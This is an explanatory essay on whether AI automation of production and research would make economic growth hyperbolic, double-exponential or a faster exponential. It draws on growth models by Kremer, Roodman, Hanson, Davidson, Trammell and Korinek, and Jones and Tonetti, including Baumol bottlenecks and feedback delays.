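# Would AI-driven economic growth be hyperbolic or merely faster exponential?

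## Exponential and hyperbolic growth, and which of them history shows

The world economy grows by about 3% a year, and output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly steady rate for two centuries. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether and how advanced AI would change this pattern. In some growth models, AI raises the growth rate to a new steady level. In others, each gain in output speeds up the next, and the growth rate rises without limit.

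The disagreement is partly about speed and partly about shape. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, defines explosive growth by speed alone. Gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, must exceed 130% of its highest earlier level. An economy that grew at a constant rate above 30% a year would meet that definition and still be exponential. The medieval economy took centuries to double, but it may have been on a hyperbolic path.

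### Three shapes of growth

Let y stand for output, and suppose that it grows according to

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant and B measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back on its growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. If B is 0, size drops out and the growth rate is always s. This is exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long (23 years at 3%).

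If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time by the same factor. With B = 0.55 and a starting rate of 3%, the first doubling takes 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many doublings of this kind fit into a finite stretch of time, and the date on which they run out is the finite-time singularity. If T is that date, the solution of the equation is

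y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

and putting this back into the formula for the growth rate gives a simple rule:

T − t = 1/(B·g)

The time left depends only on B and the current growth rate. With B = 0.55, 61 years remain when the economy grows at 3% and 6 when it grows at 30%. Output rises about 66-fold in the 55 years between those two points, whereas steady growth at 3% would multiply it by five.

Double-exponential growth lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Each doubling of output adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth it multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of these times grows without limit, so output is finite at every date. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, points out that a 1988 model of population and technology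 by the demographer Ronald Lee produces double-exponential growth.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop applying by the singularity date at the latest. One reason is physical limits. Another, which Roodman discusses in a companion essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), is that the equation assumes that innovations spread instantly. Real innovations take time to adopt, and with those delays the same feedback produces very large but finite numbers.

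### Doomsday and the singularity

The idea of a growth curve that reaches infinity on a particular date comes from the study of population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the hyperbolic equation to two thousand years of world population estimates, with B close to 1, and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 180 billion people one year before that date. The date has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

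The level of a series can look hyperbolic for decades after its growth rate has stopped rising. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, yet in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The hyperbolic curve overtook the real population only in the 1990s.

Later writers on machine intelligence used similar words for different things. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He gave no equation for this feedback loop. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He used it to mean a limit to foresight, because people could not predict a world shaped by minds greater than theirs. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity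 to 2045 in his 2005 book, but he expected exponential and double-exponential trends and wrote that growth would stay finite, however extreme it looked. Unlike these writers, von Foerster and his colleagues had a mathematical infinity in mind, though apparently in jest.

### People, ideas and food

Von Foerster's curve had little economics behind it. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same shape from three assumptions.

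The first concerns production. Output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. Land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each additional worker adds less output than the one before. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1), which falls as population rises.

The second assumption, from Malthus, is that when income per person exceeds a subsistence level m, population grows until income is back at m. Setting income per person, A·p^(α−1), equal to m and solving for population gives p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)). Better technology therefore increases the population without lastingly raising income per person.

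The third is that every person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Because one person's use of an idea leaves it just as available to everybody else, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors: it equals c·p, with c a constant. By the second assumption population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of population = [c/(1−α)]·p

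This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. More people produce more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people. Kremer also tried assuming that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and so a shrinking percentage. That lowers B to about two thirds, but growth is still hyperbolic, so the equation can have a singularity even if ideas get harder to find.

Kremer's population table fits the prediction well until the 1960s. It lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, growing by 0.0045% a year, and 3 billion in 1960, growing by 2% a year. Population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold.

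Many other things changed over those twelve thousand years, so Kremer looked for a separate test. When the last ice age ended, the sea cut several inhabited regions off from one another, and ideas could no longer pass between them. If scale drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster. The ranking for 1500, which Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes, fits this prediction. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania came last and lacked even the boomerang and bone needles. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes a still smaller society, on Flinders Island near Tasmania, that died out.

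The ranking supports a link between scale and technology, though the link may have more than one cause. According to *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, small groups have fewer inventors and are also more likely to lose complex skills by chance. Five regions are a small sample, and a large land mass has other advantages, such as more plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison suggests that B was above 0 for much of history, but it cannot show how far above.

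The loop broke because the second assumption stopped holding. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income per person slowly rises above subsistence, and at high incomes people have fewer children. World fertility did fall as incomes rose, from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to figures Roodman cites. One leading explanation is that modern technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

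Higher output no longer produced more inventors. In the economist Charles Jones's version of the research equation, which Kremer discusses, technology then settles at a growth rate proportional to that of population, so growth is exponential as long as population grows exponentially. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) called this the cancellation of the singularity and added that AI could revive the singularity by turning money into researchers.

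### A statistical estimate

Population stopped growing hyperbolically, but total output might still be doing so. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of the hyperbolic equation to gross world product since 10,000 BCE. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, based on 4 million people with a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019.

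Roodman's model is stochastic, with random shocks at every moment that affect everything that follows. A plague can delay the takeoff by centuries and a lucky invention can bring it forward, so each run produces a different history. Roodman chose the parameters that make the recorded history most probable, which gave B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a separate estimate that corresponds to a B between 0.5 and 0.75.

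Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the singularity avoidable. It hardly did. Starting from output in 2019, the chance that a simulated path never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, and the median explosion year is 2047, give or take 16 years. The date moves with the data, though within a few decades:

| Data that Roodman used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-year steps after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
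| From 1 million BCE, ten-year steps after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, early figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred series, early figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 |

The paper appeared on a preprint server in May 2026, but its text dates from June 2020, and none of these estimates uses data from after 2019.

The 2047 date implies faster growth than the economy has recently had. By the formula for the time remaining, an economy with B = 0.55 that is 28 years from its singularity should be growing by about 6.5% a year, but actual growth averaged less than 4% between 2000 and 2019. At 3% growth, the same B puts the singularity around 2080, and if growth stays at 3%, that date moves a year later every year. Roodman's median date has already moved in a similar way, from 2031 with data ending in 2000 to 2047 with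 data ending in 2019.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was a sharper break than the model predicts. Observations since 1960 have been low in the simulated range because growth has been slower and steadier than a continuing acceleration would produce.

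The model also fits output per person badly, with half of the simulated histories for that series exploding by 6600 BCE. For most of the past, growth in world output was almost entirely growth in population, so the model's good fit to total output depends largely on the loop that has since broken. Fitted to population alone, the model gives a median explosion year of 2175.

### A smooth curve or a few steps

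The sharp break around 1820 suggests another reading of the same history, in which growth was exponential for long periods and occasionally jumped to a faster rate. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, worked this out for world product over two million years. In the version he prefers, three modes of growth follow one another:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
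|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump were of similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That is far above any usual threshold for explosive growth, but growth within the mode would still be exponential. The timing is much less certain. The next jump was due in 1976 or 1996, or will come around 2070, depending on what one assumes to be constant from mode to mode. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the jump within a century or so and grants that data on the earliest periods are poor.

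Hanson's curve has an average error of under 2%, against 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors Hanson's curve because it has more adjustable parameters, and a model with more parameters nearly always fits better. Recent growth doesn't fit Hanson's account well either. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he took this for the middle of a slow transition towards doubling every 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

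In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the data can settle the matter. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book that was already decades old. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well. His regression on the population series up to 1700 gave a range for B that included 0, the exponential case.

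Whether Kremer's table shows population growth accelerating before 1500 depends on its estimate for 1 CE. The table's figure of 170 million implies growth of about 0.04% a year over the preceding ten thousand years and 0.06% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure was 50% higher, growth was faster in the earlier period. An error of that size is within the range of plus or minus 75% that Roodman adopts for that date.

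Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, accepting that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use. But he argued that dropping them also removes some of the evidence against smooth acceleration, and that three exponentials fit very badly with how growth sped up after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. He also thinks that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for such different reasons that a single equation for all of them would be surprising. Both accept that growth accelerated after 1500 but disagree about what came before, so the evidence does not settle the dispute.

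Roodman checked in two ways how much data errors could affect his results. In the tests in the last rows of his table, he cut the oldest figures to about a third or raised them almost threefold, with smaller changes for later dates. The median year moved by only three or four years. However, these tests shift all the early figures in the same direction, while the 1 CE figure may be wrong relative to its neighbours. He also replaced his estimates of early output with those of the economic historian Brad De Long, which moved the date by nine years. Neither check rules out a flat growth rate between the spread of farming and 1500.

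In the same discussion, Roodman also objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when any B above 0 leads to a singularity. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that all the episodes are over, but he did not think that growth in steps implied a less explosive future. If each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and gives way after a similar number of doublings, the modes shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into a finite time, which would also produce a singularity.

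That conclusion holds only if the steps continue, and two or three past transitions are weak evidence that they will. They are a better reason not to assume the present rate is permanent. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* argues more modestly that growth has risen greatly over history for reasons economists only partly understand, and that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. Whether AI would cause one depends on whether it can do what population growth once did in Kremer's loop.

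## How automating production and research could accelerate growth

Kremer's loop broke because higher incomes stopped producing more people. Economies can still use higher output to build more machines, but machines need workers, so a second excavator adds little without a second driver. If machines could also do the work of the driver and of the engineer who designs excavators, extra output would again bring more workers and inventors.

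The shape of the resulting growth depends on which jobs machines take over. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; revised 2025) compares the cases in a review of growth models.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines do all the work of production. Output is then A·K, where K is the stock of machines and A, the level of technology, is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people invest a share i of output in new machines, the stock grows at a rate of i·A, ignoring wear. With A = 0.5 and i = 0.4, that is 20% a year. As long as technology stays constant, so does this rate, and growth is exponential, though far faster than today's.

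If technology improves at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate rises with it, and growth is double-exponential. The difference from ordinary exponential growth can take decades to matter. When technology improves by 2% a year, the growth rate of the machine stock takes 35 years to go from 20% to 40%. Until then, most of the extra speed comes from the automation itself.

People could slow the process by consuming the proceeds instead of investing them, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration. Robots also don't have to become cheap to replace workers. In a growing economy, wages rise while the cost of a given robot does not, so a machine that can do all human work at some price will eventually cost less than human workers.

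### Machines that do research

If machines do the research while production still needs people, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's research equation,

growth rate of technology = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. A β above 0 means that the same effort yields slower growth as technology advances. To keep technology growing at a constant rate, research effort must grow β/λ times as fast as technology does. The inverse, λ/β, is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

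*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the two growth rates for the United States and for single industries. For the economy as a whole, r is about 0.32, so doubling technology takes almost nine times the cumulative research. For computer chips, r is about 5, because chips improved about five times as fast as research effort grew. Ideas still got harder to find in both cases, but much more slowly for chips, where keeping up the pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The estimate for chips is too high if the industry borrowed much from other fields, because it is calculated as if the industry's own researchers made all of the progress.

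When machines do the research, R depends on the number of machines, which grows with output and so with technology. This adds a factor of A^λ to the equation, making the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(λ−β). That is the hyperbolic equation with λ − β in place of B, so growth is hyperbolic only if λ exceeds β, meaning r is above 1. With r at 0.32, the economy is far below this threshold. Growth would fade if the population stayed constant, and even with a growing population, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would raise long-run technology growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

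The transition could still be fast. They estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. At r = 0.32, a thousandfold rise in cumulative research would make technology about nine times better. If this happened over eight years, technology would improve by more than 30% a year before growth died down.

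AI might also change r. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, whose work the review cites, argue that average talent fell as the research workforce expanded, and that r would be about 0.6 without that decline. An AI developer could avoid this loss by running many copies of its best model. Other forces lower r. If experiments must run in sequence, extra researchers stop helping beyond some point. An innovator also profits only until a rival does better, so faster research shortens that period and can discourage investment.

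### Both together

Automating both production and research creates a single feedback loop in which more machines do more research, and better technology lets each machine build more machines. Ideas may keep getting harder to find, but machines can now increase the supply of researchers by building more machines. In this case, Trammell and Korinek find hyperbolic growth for any value of β, as long as more research yields at least some more technology.

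Combining the two equations gives B = λ/(1+β) for the stock of machines. If λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the value corresponding to the economy-wide r of 0.32, then B is about 0.24. By the rule for the time remaining, a machine stock growing 20% a year on this path would reach its singularity in about 20 years.

| Work that machines take over | Condition | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology fixed | Exponential, at a much higher rate |
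| Production | Technology improves steadily | Double-exponential |
| Research | λ below β | Exponential, at a rate tied to population growth |
| Research | λ equal to β | Exponential with a constant population, double-exponential with a growing one |
| Research | λ above β | Hyperbolic |
| Both | Technology can improve only at a fixed rate | Double-exponential |
| Both | More research speeds up technology | Hyperbolic |

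Partial automation can be enough. Let α measure how strongly output responds to the stock of machines (about a third today, going by capital's share of income), and let f be the share of research that machines do. For this case the condition for hyperbolic growth in the review comes down to

r·f + α > 1

With r = 0.32 and fully automated research, α would have to exceed 0.68, which means machines would have to take over about half of the work people now do in production.

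### The returns to software research

The economy-wide r averages over fields as different as farming and chip design, and AI depends mostly on chips and software. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power is needed to reach a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of r for software. Their central values range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, with image recognition at 1.26. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

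These numbers fall on both sides of the threshold of 1, and each is a ratio of two growth rates that nobody measures well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model size and which stages of training the estimates cover. If research effort triples every year, a 1.5-fold gain implies an r of 0.4 and a tenfold gain implies an r of 2.1.

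Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but these companies also use most of their research computing power for experiments, and outsiders don't know how much staff and computing power each contribute. Some software improvements help only in large training runs, so part of the progress now attributed to better software would stop if computing power stopped growing.

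For chips, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts with an r of 5 and lowers it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and lowers it to about 4 to allow for the easiest gains running out. Each step is a rough guess, but all the results are well above 1.

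### How much automation is enough

In practice AI will take over different shares of different activities, and progress in one helps the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for a whole network of research fields. With their estimates of the returns, growth is hyperbolic if

1·f(software) + 5·f(hardware) + 0.53·f(general research) + f(production) > 1

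where each f is the share of tasks in that activity that machines have taken over. Hardware here means research on chips, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. The coefficient of 0.53 is consistent with the 0.32 of Bloom and colleagues. Better technology also pays for more ordinary capital, which raises output further, and dividing 0.32 by a labour share of 60% gives 0.53.

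Because the terms add up, no single activity needs full automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in all four activities | 1.00 | On the boundary |
| 20% of hardware research only | 1.00 | On the boundary |
| All software research only | 1.00 | On the boundary |
| All general research only | 0.53 | No lasting acceleration |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Hyperbolic |

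When the sum equals 1, the feedback exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth is exponential. Automating more than about 13% of every activity raises the sum above 1. So does fully automating software research, if the other activities are also slightly automated. With 5% automation in those other activities, a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent AI progress produces a singularity within six years. Hardware research accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds 1 in that scenario.

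The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, so tasks that only people can do never hold back progress on automated ones. With bottlenecks, the result holds only if automation spreads fast enough. The simulation also assumes that people invest about two thirds of output, whereas the world now invests about a quarter. The condition for a singularity does not depend on the investment share, so a lower share would delay the singularity but not prevent it.

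The coefficients matter more for whether growth accelerates at all. If the hardware coefficient is 3 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation everywhere rises from 13% to 18%, but growth still accelerates in the scenario with fully automated software research, which scores 1.23. If the return to software is 0.5, the bottom of the range that Forethought considers reasonable today, the same scenario reaches only 0.83 and the acceleration fades. The six-year figure is therefore one result from an uncertain range, and the software coefficient most needs better data.

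### What self-improving AI adds to the condition

Tadepalli's autumn 2026 paper looks more closely at the software term. It holds computing power and the number of human researchers fixed and divides software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks. The returns on capability and efficiency must therefore both exceed 1, whereas in the condition of Davidson and colleagues a strong term can make up for a weak one.

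His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, though he does not treat that figure as a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so whether software alone can sustain an acceleration depends mainly on how fast AI companies are reducing the computing power needed for a given research task.

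Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much research productivity must rise with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, for acceleration to sustain itself. This avoids having to count automated tasks. In their calculation, r is 1 and a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capability by 6.5%, on a scale where one index point is roughly a doubling or tripling of capability. Research productivity must then rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point.

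They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers said AI had sped them up about fourfold. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded. That appears clearly below the threshold, especially since they think the fourfold figure is too high. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point was probably rising over the period, so the latest value could be closer to the threshold.

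Passing the threshold would not guarantee faster economic growth. The same paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that raise output. AI might become very good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and remain mediocre at messier work. Software progress would then accelerate while economic growth did not. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, f(software) would be high and the other shares would stay near zero.

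Reinvested revenue could also accelerate growth. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve AI further. This loop already operates inside AI companies and can speed up AI progress before total output responds. If greater AI capability raises output enough, the loop could even sustain an acceleration without better algorithms.

### Simulations of the transition

Such a condition identifies the shape of growth at a given level of automation, but not how long the economy takes to reach that level. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, began a line of models that also address the timing. Davidson asked whether world output could grow by 30% a year before 2100. He found that standard growth models often give this result once AI can replace human labour, because output can then buy every input that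 production and research need. Doubling all the inputs doubles output even with the same technology, and the extra research also improves the technology. Growth in these models is hyperbolic until it reaches some limit.

Davidson's next model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), follows the transition year by year. In the model, AI can do more tasks as its computing power and software improve, and its growing value attracts more investment in both. His median estimate is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Progress speeds up during those years, but it cannot accelerate indefinitely because the model includes ceilings on both hardware and software.

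GATE (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, adds investors who look ahead and decide how much to spend on computing power and other capital. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of another, at 0.61. At any value below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output. Installing capital quickly also costs extra, which slows the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek describe GATE as pointing to nearly complete automation of research within several years and rapid growth afterwards, though they note that parts of the calibration are speculative. Its growth rates also depend on the assumptions users choose. Growth in the fast phase is explosive in speed, but the phase is a transition between two regimes rather than a hyperbola that continues to a singularity.

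### Feedback that takes time

The hyperbolic results above ignore the delays that Roodman pointed out. In AI research, a new model can't help build the next one until it has been designed, trained and deployed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether AI progress can have a singularity.

If every round takes equally long, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. For example, adding the square of the current level each round gives only double-exponential growth, although the same rule gives hyperbolic growth in an equation without delays. A singularity requires rounds to shrink quickly enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of two years, one year, half a year and so on add up to four years,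 but if rounds shrink only as slowly as the doubling times in double-exponential growth, their total length is infinite.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Changing the software around a finished model may take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better, and they would soon run out. He therefore finds it plausible that AI progress would start as exponential growth at human speed, go through a period of rising growth rates, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

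The same reasoning applies to an economy that has to build factories and power stations. The need to build them makes a singularity less likely, but does much less to limit the growth rate. If a round of building could never take less than a year and each round doubled output, growth would settle at 100% a year, which is exponential and more than three times the usual threshold for explosive growth.

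## What could keep growth from exploding

The time it takes to build things slows each round of growth, but a shortage of something machines can't supply could end the acceleration. The shortage might be of work that only people can do, results from long experiments, official permission, or energy.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did when it was written. Musicians' wages have risen anyway, because other industries became more productive and would otherwise have hired the musicians away. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises in some activities but not in others, spending shifts towards the others, and their slow progress increasingly determines overall growth.

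The strength of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose an economy has two tasks, each with half of all spending, and a σ of 0.5. If machines become ten times as productive at one task, total output rises by 82%. If they become infinitely productive at it, output only doubles. The tenfold improvement cuts that task's share of spending to 9%, so further progress on it adds little to output. With σ at 1 or above, infinite output of one task would make total output infinite.

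*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds the cost disease into a growth model in which output requires many tasks, σ is below 1, and machines gradually take over more of the work. Automation raises capital's share of income, while the growing abundance of machines lowers it. The two effects can balance, so growth can stay exponential while people do an ever smaller share of the tasks. A singularity requires machines to take over every essential task, in research as well as production, because any essential task left to people limits total output however well machines do everything else.

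### What infinite software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for the effect of making machines infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes:

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is those tasks' current share of GDP, and the gain is the ratio of new output to old. Software is about 2% of US GDP. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a rise of about 2%. If cognitive work earns half of all labour income, and so a third of GDP, then with σ = 0.3 an infinite supply of it would raise output by 19%.

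The result for cognitive work depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 (the value in GATE) | 3.2% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. A later draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives a figure of 19% from Jones's latest essay, in which cognitive work makes up half of all inputs instead of a third. The 19% figure also fits a σ of 0.2.

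Other modellers choose higher values of σ, between 0.5 and 0.67 in the models Tadepalli lists. They based these values on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti think such estimates are too high for this purpose. When wages rise, firms also automate new tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

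The history of computing is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.2 or 0.6. A chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of US output has stayed at roughly 3% to 4.5% since the mid-1980s, even though computers have improved about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

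The formula also leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If everyone now in cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. The gain would still happen only once. Spread over ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back unless something else improved.

### Three endings

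Jones and Tonetti simulate continued automation in an economy where people spend part of output on research, research improves machines, and firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Better machines therefore lead to more automation, which raises output and pays for more research.

To calibrate the model to US history, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of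 labour and capital) would have been lost. They call the measurement "heroic", and a language model's judgement of factory work in 1957 is weak evidence. The calculation still shows why improving machines at tasks they already do adds less to growth than automating new tasks.

The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. These are the results in the March 2026 draft:

| Tasks left to people | If machines improve as in the past | If all machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
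|---|---|---|
| Some remain forever | Growth rises for decades, then falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth rises much faster, then falls towards 0.5% a year |
| None after a finite date | Hyperbolic, with a singularity next century | Hyperbolic, with a singularity before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Exponential in the long run, at 19% a year | Hyperbolic, with a singularity before 2060 |

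The 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people get better at their own tasks. If machines improve as they have in the past, growth over the next 75 years is almost identical in all three endings.

In newer figures Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches only about 2.6% in 2075 if past trends continue, and income per person in 2060 is 15% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, up from 6.1% and 9.6% in the March draft. This fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than double what the United States has had, so 2030 and 2040 are better read as 10 and 20 years after such a change begins.

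Even in the fast scenario, weak links delay the explosion. The feedback in the March draft corresponds to a B of 1.06, and growth starts at 4.2%. The rule for the time remaining then gives a singularity in less than 23 years, but in the full simulation it takes about 40, because human tasks hold output back until nearly all of them are automated.

### A shape that depends on one parameter

The 19% in the table comes from a formula for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero:

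long-run growth = Φ·n/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the total feedback from output to research and automation and back to output. With Φ = 0.95 and n = 1%, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. Small changes in Φ have large effects. A value of 0.90 gives 9% a year and 0.97 gives 32%. At 1 or above, no steady rate exists and growth is hyperbolic. With a constant population and Φ below 1, growth would fade to nothing, so the 19% also requires the population to keep growing by 1% a year indefinitely.

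In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5 and calculated a Φ of 1.40 from the same historical record. Growth in that version was hyperbolic, with a singularity roughly 178 years away. Changing σ to 0.3 and recalibrating the model made growth exponential. The forecasts for this century changed little. Income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January version, 13% in March and 15% in May. The historical record therefore constrains the model's predictions of how fast income will grow over the next few decades much better than its predictions of whether growth is hyperbolic or exponential.

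### How quickly the last tasks must go

Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth as long as machines took over the scarce human tasks before the cost disease caused those tasks to absorb most spending.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, while labour's share of income is stable, growth in income per person equals people's own improvement plus x/(1−σ), where x is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. People gain because they can concentrate on fewer tasks. For growth of 30% a year at σ = 0.3, x must be about 21%, twelve times the historical rate. If x stays at 21%, growth stays at 30% and is exponential. Hyperbolic growth requires x to keep rising, so that the last human tasks disappear by a finite date.

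One reason to expect x to rise is that weak links attract investment. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model an economy where using machines for a task generates data that make machines better at it. When σ is below 1, firms put more capital into the tasks where machines lag, which generates more data on those tasks and helps machines catch up. Automation then outweighs the Baumol effect, and in the long run capital does all the production. Machines can't catch up this way on tasks that nobody lets them attempt, or on tasks where practice yields little usable data.

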